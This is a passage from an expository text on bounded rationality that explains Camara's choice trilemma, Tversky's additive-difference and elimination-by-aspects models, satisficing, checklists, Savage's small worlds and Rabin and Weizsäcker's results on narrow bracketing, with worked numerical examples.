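An agent that can't find the best combination might settle for one that is nearly as good. Camara's Theorem 4 concerns what this does to its preferences. For many objectives, no way of choosing can have all three of these properties:

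- It is tractable.
- It is rational, which means that it exactly maximises the expected value of some utility function, though not necessarily the agent's real objective.
- It is approximately optimal, which means that it always achieves at least some fixed fraction of the best possible result, however many decisions there are.

Camara calls this the choice trilemma, because an agent can have any two of the properties but not all three. The theorem assumes that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve 3-SAT, even when given a hint of polynomial length that depends only on the size of the input. This conjecture, written NP ⊄ P/poly, is stronger than P ≠ NP but weaker than the conjecture behind Theorem 2.

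Suppose the objective is the square root of total income, and the agent faces 100 decisions with two options each. In each decision, the agent can bet on an event shared by all the decisions, which has a probability of 2/102, or on an event specific to that decision, which has a probability of 1/102. Only one of these events can happen, and a winning bet pays 1.

An agent that makes each decision separately always bets on the shared event, because it is twice as likely as any one of the separate events. It wins all 100 bets or none, so the expected value of its objective is (2/102) × √100, or about 0.20. If it always bet on the separate events, it would almost certainly win exactly one bet, for an expected value of 100/102, or about 0.98. With 10,000 decisions, deciding separately achieves about 2% of the best result.

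A cleverer agent might consider some of the decisions together, but if it is rational and tractable, its decisions can't interact too densely. A large group of them must then not interact with each other at all, and within that group the agent chooses as if its utility function were additively separable. In Camara's proof, the agent faces the bets only in those decisions. As the total number of decisions grows, so does the group, and the fraction that the agent achieves falls towards zero.

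A simple greedy algorithm avoids this failure. The agent takes the decisions in order and picks the option that adds most to its objective, given its earlier choices and assuming that all later decisions will add nothing. In the example, it makes the first bet on the shared event. A second bet on that event would add only (2/102) × (√2 − 1), or 0.83/102, so the agent bets on a separate event instead, which adds 1/102. It makes each remaining bet on its own separate event for the same reason and achieves a total of 101/102, the best possible.

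The greedy algorithm achieves at least half the utility of the best combination if more income is never worse and each extra unit adds no more than the one before. If the agent received all the income from the best combination on top of the income from its own choices, the total would be worth at least as much as the best combination alone. But the extra income would add no more than the agent's own choices did, because the agent picked the option that added most at each decision. So the best combination is worth at most twice as much as the greedy one.

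This agent violates the continuity axiom because it gives earlier decisions absolute priority over later ones, as lexicographic preferences do. Other methods depart further from the axioms. For the fruit function, a randomised algorithm guarantees about 63% of the best result, but it may choose differently when given the same menu twice. An agent can also run the greedy algorithm alongside any rational and tractable method and take the better result. It then never does worse than the rational method and sometimes does much better.

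Camara concludes that an agent with limited time can have good reason to violate the expected utility axioms. The argument is convincing if the agent cares about guarantees of this kind, but the fractions depend on where zero is set on the utility scale. Camara assigns a utility of 0 to the outcome in which every decision pays nothing, but under the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem the choice of zero is arbitrary. If the objective were 1 plus the square root of income, the agent's preferences would be the same, but deciding separately in the example would achieve 60% of the best result instead of 20%. The agent loses the same amount of utility either way, and whether that loss counts as large depends on what else is at stake.

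### Observed choices and tractable preferences

An earlier paper by Federico Echenique, Daniel Golovin and Adam Wierman (2011) seems to point the other way. It studies consumers who buy goods within a budget. According to *Tractable Choice*, Camara's 2023 summary of the theorems, the paper proves that if any preferences can explain a finite set of a consumer's choices, then tractable preferences can do so too. An economist who sees only the consumer's purchases could therefore never show that the consumer must be solving an intractable problem.

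The two results answer different questions. Echenique and colleagues start with a finite record of choices and look for some tractable preferences that fit it. The record leaves most comparisons open, so many preferences can fit it. Camara starts with one utility function and asks whether an algorithm could use it to choose from every possible menu, however many decisions the menu involves.

Finite records are equally inconclusive in Camara's own model. Suppose an economist sees an agent choose among lotteries that involve at most 30 decisions, and the choices fit some complicated utility function. The economist could keep that function for the first 30 decisions and assume that each further decision adds a separate term. The new function still fits every observed choice, and it is Hadwiger separable because its Hadwiger number is at most 30 however many decisions there are. Choosing by it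 also takes polynomial time, although the algorithm might have to check 2³⁰ combinations of yes-or-no options for the first 30 decisions.

Symmetry changes this, because it lets the economist draw conclusions about decisions that the agent hasn't faced. If the agent strictly prefers to bet on heads for one fruit and tails for another, its utility function can't be both symmetric and additively separable, because such a function would rate the hedged bets and the matching bets equally. If the economist knows that the agent's preferences are symmetric, they can conclude from this one choice, by Theorem 1, that the agent can't be both rational and tractable.

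### Budgets

In *The complexity of the consumer problem*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2021) show that the consumer's problem is NP-hard when some goods are indivisible, and they doubt that people can solve it optimally. Their conclusion is more pessimistic than that of Echenique and colleagues but doesn't contradict it, because the problem can be intractable for some utility functions while others that are easier to maximize explain the same purchases.

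Gilboa and colleagues' result also differs from Camara's in that a budget can make the choice hard even if the utility function is additively separable. Suppose the shopper has £10. One item costs £6 and has a utility of 10, and two others each cost £5 and have a utility of 8. The £6 item gives the most utility per pound, but if she buys it, she can't afford anything else. The two £5 items together give her 16. She can't decide on each item separately, because each purchase affects what else she can afford.

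Camara's agent has no budget, so additive separability is enough to make its choices easy. If the model also includes menus with budgets, fewer utility functions remain tractable. Theorem 1 still holds, because it is only about which functions are intractable.

The shopper's problem is less hard in practice than the term NP-hard suggests. If all prices are in whole pounds, she can find the best basket for every budget from £1 to £100 by considering one item at a time. With 1,000 items, this takes about 100,000 steps. The time grows with the size of the budget, so the method becomes slow only when prices and budgets have many digits. But it requires that each item's utility not depend on what else is in the basket. If items interact, as pasta and sauce do, the best basket may be much harder to find.

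Gilboa and colleagues suggest that households handle the problem with simpler methods. They may keep separate budgets for different kinds of spending, which economists call mental accounting, or copy one another. *Consumer Choice as Constrained Imitation* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler, 2015) proposes such copying as an alternative to the standard theory.

### Small and restricted menus

Camara's theorems concern how the time needed to choose grows with the number of decisions. They don't imply that any particular menu is hard. Ten yes-or-no decisions have only 1,024 combinations, which a computer can check almost instantly. For any single menu, however large, there is a fast algorithm that stores the best answer and returns it when that menu comes up. Tractability also doesn't guarantee that a choice is easy. An algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps runs in polynomial time, but it would be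 too slow to use even for ten decisions.

Choosing from some kinds of menu stays easy as the menu grows. If there is no uncertainty and more of every feature is better, the agent can take the largest amount available for each decision. In the fruit example, choosing also stays easy with many fruits if there are few chance events. The agent considers one fruit at a time and keeps a list of the sets of events in which it could already have something to eat. With ten events there are at most 1,024 such sets, so 1,000 fruits with two options each take about two million steps. This shortcut doesn't make the menus in the reduction from MAX 2-SAT easy, because the reduction adds an event for every clause.

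Choosing can also be easier when the options are divisible. The insurance company's problem is hard partly because it has to accept or reject each contract as a whole. If the company is risk-averse and can take any share of each contract, its expected utility has no separate peaks, so it can improve its mix of contracts in small steps without getting stuck at one that is only better than similar mixes. Standard algorithms can then find a nearly optimal mix in polynomial time. They can do the same for a risk-averse investor who can buy any fraction of a share, even though her utility function isn't additively separable.

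Camara accepts that maximising expected utility may be tractable on a restricted class of menus, and recommends that economists check whether it is for the menus in their models. But an algorithm that is fast and accurate on those menus may be slower or less accurate on others. An economist who assumes that an agent always chooses optimally from one class of menus therefore has to explain why the agent would prioritise that class.

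### Hard cases may be rare

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so an algorithm might still solve almost every menu quickly. Camara's proofs use menus built to encode logic problems, and the theorems don't show how often an insurer or a shopper would face similar ones.

Camara answers objections to worst-case analysis with the example of an algorithm that takes one minute for 99% of menus and a year for the other 1%. An agent could run it for a minute and, if it hasn't finished, pick an option anyway. This agent always chooses in time, so its behavior is tractable. But it isn't rational by the usual definition, which requires the best choice from every menu. Camara therefore argues that people who object to worst-case analysis should want a more flexible definition of rationality, not a different definition of tractability.

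This defends the theorems but limits what they mean for the agent. If the agent meets the hard menus only 1% of the time and loses little when it does, it has no reason to regret breaking the axioms. It would have more reason to worry if the hard menus were the most important, or if someone else could choose which menus it faced. A seller who knew where the agent's method went wrong could design offers to exploit it, and the agent's average loss on ordinary menus would then be a poor guide to how much it could lose.

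## Deciding between options without a global utility function

An agent that knows its utility function may still struggle to find the best combination of options. But an agent can often choose correctly between two options without knowing the utility of either. In a local decision like this, the agent considers only how the options differ, as the commuter did when she weighed the sandwich's taste against its price.

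### Cancelling shared features

Suppose outcomes have 1,000 features and the agent's utility function is additively separable. Two options, x and y, differ only in the first three features. The difference in their utilities is then

u(x) − u(y) = [u₁(x₁) − u₁(y₁)] + [u₂(x₂) − u₂(y₂)] + [u₃(x₃) − u₃(y₃)]

The other 997 terms are the same for both options, so they cancel, whatever their values. The agent has to value only three differences, instead of the 2,000 terms it would need to calculate both utilities in full. It needs a common unit to weigh a gain in one feature against a loss in another, but it doesn't need to know where zero lies on any feature's scale, because a constant added to u₁ cancels too.

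*Modelling Preferences* (Bouyssou, Marchant and colleagues, 2015) shows how to find such a unit with the example of Thierry, a student choosing a sports car. An analyst describes a car that costs €16,500 and takes 29.5 seconds in an acceleration test, then asks him what time would make a €17,500 car equally good. The two cars have the same pick-up, brakes and roadholding, so those three terms cancel. If Thierry answers 29.2 seconds, a 0.3-second improvement is worth €1,000 to him, whether the cars have good brakes or bad ones.

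The agent saves this work only if it knows which features differ. Checking all 1,000 features for a match could take a while, though seeing that two values are the same is usually easier than saying how good they are. The agent can often skip the check because it knows what its action can affect. An uncertain feature also cancels if it has the same probabilities under both options.

### When the unchanged features matter

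Additive separability is more than a local decision needs. It is enough that the ranking of the changed features doesn't depend on the unchanged ones, which means that the changed features are preferentially independent of the rest. The agent can then imagine any convenient values for the other 997 features, compare the options, and rely on the answer. For example, suppose no feature is ever negative and

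u(x) = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃) × (1 + x₄ + … + x₁₀₀₀)

This function isn't additively separable, because the second bracket determines how much a gain in the first three features is worth. But the second bracket is always positive, so the option with the larger total for the first three features is always better. If the changed features are uncertain, the agent needs the stronger condition of utility independence.

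The local answer can be wrong when this condition fails. Suppose a patient with a headache is choosing between ibuprofen and paracetamol. Ibuprofen works better for her and costs the same, so she picks it. But she also takes a blood thinner, and taking ibuprofen with it raises the risk of serious bleeding. She will take the blood thinner whichever painkiller she chooses, but it makes paracetamol the better choice.

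She could avoid the mistake by adding the risk of bleeding to her list of features, since the two options differ in that risk. Bouyssou and colleagues cite several authors who think that failures of independence almost always come from a poor choice of features. But someone who forgets the blood thinner will probably forget to list the risk of bleeding too.

Some preferences depend on the features that the options share, however the agent describes those features. Bouyssou and colleagues give the example of judging a schedule by the constraint it satisfies least well. Suppose two schedules both satisfy one constraint to degree 0.6, and satisfy another to degrees 0.5 and 0.7. The first schedule scores 0.5 and the second scores 0.6, so the second is better. If the shared degree falls to 0.3, both schedules score 0.3, and a manager who looked only at the constraint that differs would pay for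 an improvement that doesn't raise the score.

Even when features interact, an agent can still decide locally if it knows which ones do. It holds the features that interact with the changed ones at their actual values. Braziunas and Boutilier's local questions are similar, but use default values for those features.

### Tversky's additive-difference model

An agent that already compares options feature by feature might not give each difference its full weight. It might neglect small differences, or treat a difference twice as large as less than twice as important. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, describes such agents with the additive-difference model. To compare x with y, the agent takes three steps:

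1. For each feature i, find the difference in value, δᵢ = uᵢ(xᵢ) − uᵢ(yᵢ).
2. Transform it into φᵢ(δᵢ). Each function φᵢ is continuous and increasing, and φᵢ(−δ) = −φᵢ(δ), so an advantage for x counts exactly as much as the same advantage for y.
3. Add the results. Choose x if the sum is positive and y if it is negative.

Features the options share still don't affect the choice, because φᵢ(0) = 0. If every transformation is linear, so that φᵢ(δ) = tᵢδ for some positive tᵢ, the agent makes the same choices as one that maximises an additively separable utility function.

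Tversky gives several reasons for working with differences. An agent that separately scores two options with n features has to put 2n values on a common scale. An agent that works with differences makes n comparisons within features, then puts only n differences on a common scale. The comparisons within features are simpler because both values have the same units. They also make it obvious when one option is better in every respect, and they make it easy to approximate. For example, someone choosing between two houses may feel that the differences in style and location offset each other, and consider only whether the larger house is worth the extra money.

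However, Tversky proved that transforming the differences usually makes choices intransitive:

- With three or more features, choices are transitive if and only if every transformation is linear.
- With two features, they are transitive if and only if the two transformations are the same apart from a change of unit, so that φ₁(δ) = φ₂(tδ) for some positive t.
- With one feature, they are always transitive.

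Take three options whose features have the values A = (3, 2, 1), B = (1, 3, 2) and C = (2, 1, 3), and suppose the agent takes the cube root of each difference.

| Comparison | Differences | Sum of cube roots | Choice | Sum without transformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with B | 2, −1, −1 | 1.26 − 1 − 1 = −0.74 | B | 0 |
| B with C | −1, 2, −1 | −1 + 1.26 − 1 = −0.74 | C | 0 |
| C with A | −1, −1, 2 | −1 − 1 + 1.26 = −0.74 | A | 0 |

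The agent chooses B over A, C over B, and A over C, so no utility function can represent its choices. Each winner has two small advantages, which outweigh the loser's single large one because the cube root shrinks it. If the transformations are linear and weight the features equally, all three options tie, because each option's feature values add up to 6. Cubing the differences instead reverses the cycle.

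The cycle doesn't depend on the tie. If all three of A's values rise by 0.1, A has the highest total, at 6.3. But the cube roots of its differences from B (2.1, −0.9 and −0.9) add up to about −0.65, so the agent still chooses B over A. The other two choices also stay the same.

The proof of the theorem concerns options that the agent finds exactly equal. With two features and the same transformation φ for both, the agent prefers the option with the larger advantage, whatever φ is. With three features, advantages of α and β in two of them can together offset a disadvantage in the third, and transitivity determines how large that disadvantage must be. If x and y are equally good, and y and z are equally good, then x and z must be too, so differences that offset each other must still do so when added together. An advantage of α offsets a disadvantage of α, and an advantage of β offsets a disadvantage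 of β, so the two advantages together must offset a disadvantage of α + β. Therefore φ(α) + φ(β) = φ(α + β), and the only continuous functions with this property are linear. The cube root fails because two advantages of 1 offset a disadvantage of 8 instead of 2.

The theorem assumes that features can vary continuously, so that options with the necessary differences exist. An agent with a short list of options may never meet a cycle. Tversky notes that an observer who didn't know the transformations could find it very hard to discover a cycle.

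Evidence suggests that people choose in roughly this way. *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences* reviews experiments on risky choice and reports that a simplified additive-difference model fits most individuals' choices very well. Many people whose choices were transitive seemed to use an even simpler rule based on only one feature.

### Satisficing

An agent can choose without comparing the options with each other. Herbert Simon introduced the term "satisficing" for choosing an option that is good enough. Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, treats it as a rule for when to stop searching. The agent sets an aspiration level, examines the options one at a time and takes the first that meets it.

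The agent has to know its aspiration level and be able to tell whether an option meets it. An agent that wants to stop at the best possible moment needs more information, because it should stop when the chance of finding something better, multiplied by the expected improvement, is less than the cost of searching further. Schmidtz points out that people often lack this information, and that it may not be worth gathering for a choice between brands of toothpaste.

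If a fraction p of the options are satisfactory and they appear in random order, the agent examines about 1/p of them on average. Suppose the commuter is looking for a flat. The value of each flat is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, and each viewing costs her 2. Her average result depends on her aspiration level:

| Aspiration level | Viewings | Value of the flat | Value minus cost of viewings |
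|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50 | 48 |
| 50 | 2 | 75 | 71 |
| 65 | 2.9 | 82.5 | 76.8 |
| 80 | 5 | 90 | 80 |
| 95 | 20 | 97.5 | 57.5 |

The best level is 80. If she already has a flat worth 80, the next viewing has a 20% chance of turning up a better one, by 10 on average. The expected improvement is therefore 2, which equals the cost of a viewing. She could calculate the level if she knew all this, but she can also do well with a rough guess. A level that is 15 too low loses her about 3, while one that is 15 too high loses her 22.5, so guessing low is safer.

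She can also adjust the level as she goes. Schmidtz describes a buyer who lowers it after two disappointing weeks, and another who raises it after finding a satisfactory house within five minutes. He suspects that satisficing works best when people know exactly what they want. Jay Rosenberg told Schmidtz that he had listed the features he wanted in a house and resolved to take the first one with at least 85% of them. The first house Rosenberg saw had 85%, and he bought it.

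Whether a utility function can represent a satisficer's choices depends on the order in which the options appear. Suppose the commuter always views flats in order of street number and takes the last one if none is satisfactory. A utility function that represents her choices gives every satisfactory flat a higher number than every unsatisfactory one. It also gives satisfactory flats higher numbers the earlier she sees them, and unsatisfactory flats higher numbers the later she sees them.

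If the order of the flats varies, she may take flat a over flat b one week and b over a the next. A function that is 1 for satisfactory flats and 0 for the rest still fits her choices, as long as her standard stays the same. If she lowers her standard during the search, even this function can fail. After three bad flats, she might accept one she would have rejected at first, even though the next flat on the list met her original standard.

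### Lexicographic rules and checklists

A lexicographic rule also avoids trade-offs, but it compares the available options with each other. The agent goes through its criteria in a fixed order, most important first. At each one, it eliminates the options that fail, unless they all do. *A Million Answers to Twenty Questions* (Mandler, Manzini and Mariotti, 2008) calls such a list of yes-or-no criteria a checklist. One of its examples is a rule for doctors deciding whether to give a child with pneumonia a particular antibiotic. They withhold it if the child has had a fever for less than two days or is under three years old, and prescribe it otherwise.

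The agent needs to know the order of the criteria and which options meet each one, but not how much any criterion is worth. With m options and k criteria, it makes at most m × k checks. Ten flats and twenty criteria take at most 200 checks, and usually far fewer, because the agent eliminates flats along the way.

Mandler and colleagues prove that an agent that chooses with a checklist always maximises some utility function. To construct one, they give an option 1/3 for meeting the first criterion, 1/9 for the second, 1/27 for the third, and so on. Each criterion is then worth more than all the later ones combined. If the commuter checks whether a flat is quiet, then whether it is near the station, then whether it has a balcony, a flat that is only quiet has a utility of 0.33, while a noisy flat near the station with a balcony has 0.15.

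This is consistent with the earlier example of lexicographic preferences on the unit square, which have no utility function, because those preferences cannot be written as a checklist. A checklist must settle every choice after finitely many criteria, but an agent with those preferences compares exact quantities. Turning the first coordinate into yes-or-no criteria would require an endless list of thresholds, so the agent would never reach the second coordinate.

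A short checklist can distinguish many levels of desirability, but the agent first has to find the right criteria. Suppose there are eight levels, numbered from 1 (worst) to 8 (best). Mandler and colleagues use three criteria: whether an option's level is in {5, 6, 7, 8}, in {3, 4, 7, 8}, and in {2, 4, 6, 8}. The answers give the three binary digits of the level number minus one. To apply the third criterion, an agent with no simpler way to recognise options at even-numbered levels would have to rank the options first, which is the work it was trying to avoid.

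The result also requires fixed criteria. Tversky describes an employer who cares far more about intelligence than experience but knows that test scores are unreliable. The employer therefore chooses the more intelligent of two applicants only if their scores differ by more than three points, and otherwise chooses the more experienced one. Suppose the applicants are

| Applicant | Test score | Years of experience |
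|---|---|---|
| X | 120 | 6 |
| Y | 123 | 4 |
| Z | 126 | 2 |

The employer prefers X to Y and Y to Z because the preferred candidate has more experience, but prefers Z to X because of the six-point gap. Tversky calls this rule a lexicographic semiorder. It is a limiting case of the additive-difference model in which the transformation sets every difference up to the threshold to zero.

The employer could avoid cycles by sorting the scores into fixed bands, such as 120–124 and 125–129, and using experience to choose within a band. This procedure is a checklist, so it has a utility function. But the bands treat scores of 124 and 125 as different and scores of 120 and 124 as the same, which makes little sense if the scores are unreliable.

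Ignoring small differences can also lead an agent into a cycle one step at a time. In another of Tversky's examples, a car buyer starts with a basic model at $2,089. Power steering brings the price to $2,167, and the increase seems negligible. The buyer then adds a radio for $47 and power brakes for $64, and keeps adding extras until the price is $2,593. The buyer might then prefer the basic car, because the extras together aren't worth $504.

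Tversky doubts that such rules are necessarily irrational. They can approximate what a person wants with much less effort, and people who use them assume that nobody has designed the options to exploit the approximation.

### Elimination by aspects

In 1972, Tversky proposed a version of the lexicographic rule, called elimination by aspects, in which the order of the criteria varies from one occasion to the next. An aspect is a yes-or-no property, such as being quiet or costing less than a certain amount. As Kohli and Jedidi (2015), in *Error Theory for Elimination by Aspects*, set it out, the agent repeats three steps until one option remains:

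1. List the aspects that some of the remaining options have and others lack.
2. Pick one of these aspects at random, with a probability proportional to its importance.
3. Eliminate the options that lack it.

The agent has to know which aspects each option has and how important each aspect is. Every round eliminates at least one option, so m options take at most m − 1 rounds. The number of rounds also can't exceed the number of aspects.

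Kohli and Jedidi illustrate the rule with an example from Debreu. A shopper chooses between a Debussy record and two equally good recordings of the same Beethoven symphony. Suppose Beethoven has an importance of 11 and Debussy 9, and the differences between the two Beethoven recordings hardly matter. The shopper picks Debussy with probability 9/20, or 45%, and the Beethoven recordings share the other 55%.

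| Record | Chosen when there is one Beethoven recording | Chosen when there are two |
|---|---|---|
| Beethoven, first recording | 55% | 27.5% |
| Beethoven, second recording | Not available | 27.5% |
| Debussy | 45% | 45% |

When the shopper chooses between Debussy and either one of the Beethoven recordings, Beethoven is the more common choice, but when all three records are available, Debussy is the most common choice. No single utility function can predict the most common choice in both cases. Neither can a model in which each record has a fixed weight and the shopper picks it with a probability proportional to that weight. The weights would be 55 for each Beethoven recording and 45 for Debussy, so adding the second Beethoven recording would cut Debussy's share from 45% to 29%.

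However, a different utility function on each occasion can represent the choices. Kohli and Jedidi show that the rule gives the same probabilities as an agent that draws a random utility for each aspect from a suitable distribution, then uses the aspects as a checklist in order of those utilities. Tversky similarly thought that each order of aspects corresponds to a state of mind that leads to a definite choice, and that the probabilities reflect changes in the person's state of mind.

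### Savage's small worlds

All these rules assume the agent already knows the options' features. When the results are uncertain, it also has to decide which possibilities to consider. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage used the term "small world" for a simplified model of a decision. A small world groups the detailed possibilities of the full model, or "grand world", into a few broad events. Each outcome in the small world is therefore a lottery over more detailed outcomes.

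Suppose the commuter is deciding whether to take an umbrella. Her small world has two events, rain (30%) and no rain (70%):

| | Rain | No rain | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 8 | 8 | 8.0 |
| Leave it at home | 2 | 10 | 7.6 |

She decides to take it. But she was thinking of light rain, and a finer model would split rain into light rain (20%) and a storm (10%). In a storm, the umbrella breaks and her utility is 2 whether or not she takes it. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 0.2 × 8 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.7 × 8 = 7.4, so she should leave it at home.

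Her small world would have given the right answer if the "rain" entry for taking the umbrella had been 6, the average of 8 and 2 weighted by how likely light rain and storms are when it rains. In general, a small world gives each option the same expected utility as the finer model if two conditions hold:

- The probability of each broad event is the total probability of the detailed events in it.
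- The utility of each option in each broad event is the average of its utilities in the detailed events, weighted by their probabilities given the broad event.

The agent can still choose correctly when these conditions fail. If it overestimates every option by the same amount, the error cancels. Features shared by every option cancel in the same way, which is why the commuter can leave the Siberian election out of her model. Unequal errors are also harmless if they differ by less than the true gap in value between the two options.

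She can use this to test her small world without building the whole finer one. Taking the umbrella is ahead by 0.4, and storms have a probability of 10%. A problem that occurs only in storms can therefore reverse her choice only if it makes taking the umbrella worse by more than 4 in a storm. A broken umbrella makes it worse by 6, so she should include storms in her model, though she can ignore a slightly wet sleeve.

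This test works only for problems she thinks of. Savage knew that preferences in a small world could satisfy all his axioms and still imply probabilities that differed from those of the grand world. He thought it unlikely that anyone would be misled in practice, but he had trouble finding a usable test. A small world can also leave out options. *Bounded Rationality* gives the example of someone who walks along a highway because it doesn't occur to them to take a nicer route through the park. Refining the events they are considering would not correct that mistake.

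### Whether a local decider has a global utility function

An agent that always chooses by adding up untransformed differences makes exactly the same choices as one that maximises the sum of all 1,000 terms, even though the first agent never calculates that sum. Whether the first agent has a global utility function depends on whether having one means calculating it or only making choices consistent with it.

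On the behavioural reading, an agent has a utility function if its choices fit one. This agrees with the view in *Bounded Rationality* that maximising expected utility is a standard only for acts. The chapter borrows an example from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, in which a fielder can catch a ball by moving so that the angle between himself and the ball stays within a certain range, without working out where it will land. We can predict where the fielder will end up by calculating the ball's path, ignoring what happens in his head. Similarly, someone who knows an agent's utility function can predict its choices without knowing which shortcuts it takes.

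But, as with a consumer's purchases, many utility functions may fit an agent's actual choices. If the agent never faces a choice that changes feature 500, any u₅₀₀ fits its behaviour. A defender of the behavioural reading can appeal to the choices the agent would make in situations it never faces. These determine the function only if the agent would give definite and consistent answers about remote worlds, and a bounded agent might not.

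On the mechanistic reading, an agent has a utility function only if something inside it stores or calculates the values. Tversky similarly notes that adding up each option's value and adding up the differences between options can lead to the same choices, but they process information differently. Schmidtz argues that describing satisficing as a subtle form of optimising credits people with calculations and intentions they often don't have. Even if a satisficer and an optimiser choose the same house, they do so for different reasons and need different information.

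When the satisficing commuter views flats in a fixed order, the utility function that represents her choices gives higher numbers to the satisfactory flats she sees first. Those numbers predict which flat she will take, but they don't measure how much she likes each one. If an estate agent used them to decide which flat to offer her, she could end up with a worse one than she would have picked after seeing them all. The numbers would also no longer predict her choices if she saw the flats in a different order, and the agent would have to know how she chooses to foresee that.

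An agent that adds up untransformed differences is closer to having a global utility function in the mechanistic sense. If it can value a change in any of its 1,000 features in a common unit, it can build the function by choosing a zero point for each feature and adding up the terms. If it has learned to compare gains only within small groups of features, it still lacks the exchange rates between groups. An agent that takes the cube root of each difference before adding has no utility function in either sense, even though it calculates with numbers at every step.

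## What people lose by deciding one choice at a time

An agent can safely ignore other decisions, just as it can ignore other features, if they don't affect how it ranks the options in front of it. Someone who brackets narrowly makes each decision as if it were the only one, while someone who brackets broadly considers all the combinations and picks the best. Both make the same choices if utility is additively separable across the decisions, but an agent with limited time may have to bracket narrowly even when it isn't. Utility usually isn't separable across decisions about money, because two gambles add up to a single change in wealth, and how much a person minds one risk can depend on what else she stands to win or lose.

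### A pair of gambles

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked 150 students to look at two decisions together and then say what they would choose in each:

| Decision | Safe option | Risky option |
|---|---|---|
| First | A: gain $240 (84% chose this) | B: 25% chance of gaining $1,000 (16%) |
| Second | C: lose $750 (13%) | D: 75% chance of losing $1,000 (87%) |

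Most participants (73%) chose A and D, and only 3% chose B and C. But A and D give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760, while B and C give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. Economists say that B and C dominate A and D, because both outcomes are $10 better at the same probabilities. Anyone who prefers more money to less should therefore choose B and C.

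B is the same gamble as D with $1,000 added to each result. In the first decision, most people gave up $10 on average to avoid this gamble. In the second, they took it, even though they could have avoided it without giving up any money on average, because C equals the average result of D. Both choices fit a common pattern of avoiding risks when there is something to gain and taking them when there is something to lose. When Tversky and Kahneman offered another 86 people a single choice between the two combinations, all of them chose B and C.

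The students' choices were hypothetical, but real money made little difference. Tversky and Kahneman divided the amounts by 50 and let one participant in ten play the gambles they had chosen. Of 126 people, 60% still chose A and D, which now left them 20 cents worse off than B and C.

### Rabin and Weizsäcker's theorem

In *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009) prove that every narrow bracketer without constant absolute risk aversion will choose a dominated combination in some simple pair of independent decisions. People can make this mistake even if they treat gains and losses the same way.

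A person's risk premium for a lottery is its average payoff minus the sure amount that she finds exactly as good. This is the most she would give up on average to avoid the risk. Her absolute risk aversion is constant if adding the same sum to all of a lottery's payoffs never changes the premium.

Suppose instead that her utility is the square root of the amount she wins. She is risk-averse throughout, but her risk premium falls as the amounts rise. She makes two decisions separately:

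- She can have £26 or an even chance of £0 or £100. The average of the square roots is 5, so the gamble is as good as £25. She takes the £26.
- She can have £624 or an even chance of £576 or £676. The square roots are 24 and 26, so the gamble is as good as £625. She takes the gamble.

In total, she gets £602 or £702 with equal probability. If she had made the opposite choices, she would have got £624 or £724, which is £22 more in either case.

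The second gamble is the first with £576 added, but her risk premium has dropped from £25 to £1. The general proof also starts with a lottery whose premium changes when all its payoffs move by the same amount. The agent faces two choices, each between a version of the lottery and a sure amount. Where the premium is high, the sure amount is just above the lottery's value to her, so she takes it. Where the premium is low, the sure amount is just below the lottery's value to her, so she takes the lottery. She gives up almost the whole high premium to avoid the risk in the first choice, but keeps the same risk in the second, where avoiding it would mean giving up only slightly more than the low premium. Her loss can be arbitrarily close to the difference between the two premiums, which is £24 in this example.

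The proof assumes only that she can rank any two lotteries, prefers more money, and, for each lottery, finds some sure amount equally good. She needn't maximise expected utility. If she does, the theorem applies unless her utility function is a straight line or an exponential, such as −e^(−rx). Exponentials are exempt because e^(−r(x + y)) = e^(−rx) × e^(−ry). If y is the result of an independent decision, including it multiplies the expected utilities of both options by the same positive number, so it can't change which is higher.

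This protection disappears when the gambles depend on each other. Suppose someone can choose either a sure £45 or a bet that pays £100 if a coin lands heads, and in a separate decision can choose either a sure £45 or a bet that pays £100 if the same coin lands tails. If she prefers £45 to an even chance of £100, she takes £45 twice and gets £90, though the two bets together would have paid exactly £100. Rabin and Weizsäcker connect such cases with a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, which implies that the only narrow bracketers safe from such losses are those who are indifferent to risk. *Narrow Bracketing in Effort Choices* proves more generally that bracketing makes no difference to any choice if and only if the person's preferences are additive, so that U(X + Y) = U(X) + U(Y) for all bundles X and Y.

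Rabin and Weizsäcker also consider an agent that mostly evaluates the total but gives some weight to each decision on its own. If the agent's utility function lies outside the exempt family, then however small that weight is, some pair of decisions will lead it to choose a dominated combination. The theorem doesn't establish how often people face such pairs. But if a person's choices in even one pair are dominated, so is her whole set of choices, because she could have changed those two and kept the rest.

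### How often people choose a dominated combination

Rabin and Weizsäcker repeated Tversky and Kahneman's experiment in London with gains and losses of up to £10. They also asked a representative sample of Americans to make hypothetical decisions, including three new pairs with even chances. Some people made the two decisions in a pair separately, and others chose from a list of all four combinations.

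| Decisions | Average loss | Dominated choice, separate decisions | Dominated choice, listed combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair, real money, London | £0.10 | 28% | 0% |
| Original pair, survey | $10 | 66% | 6% |
| New pair with a gamble between a gain and a loss | $50 | 50% | 29% |
| New pair with positive totals | $50 | 50% | Not asked |
| New pair with less round amounts | $75 | 40% | 3% |

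In three of the four pairs available in both versions, listing the combinations almost eliminated the mistake, so deciding separately must have caused most of it. In the other pair, 29% still chose the dominated combination from the list. Rabin and Weizsäcker can't explain this result, and narrow bracketing can't be the cause, because people who saw the list made only one decision.

Rabin and Weizsäcker estimate from the survey that people made 89% of their choices by bracketing narrowly. This estimate assumes that everyone has the same utility function, but a second calculation avoids that assumption. Two groups had the same 16 combinations available, split into separate decisions in different ways. Broad bracketers would ignore the split, so their choices should have the same distribution in both groups. Once dominated combinations were excluded, the two groups' distributions overlapped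 by only 33%, so broad bracketing could explain at most 33% of the remaining choices.

People with better mathematical skills weren't significantly more likely to bracket broadly. Rabin and Weizsäcker calculate that a narrow bracketer with the average utility function they estimated could lose about $183 on a single pair of decisions with payoffs between −$1,550 and $2,500.

### Who brackets narrowly

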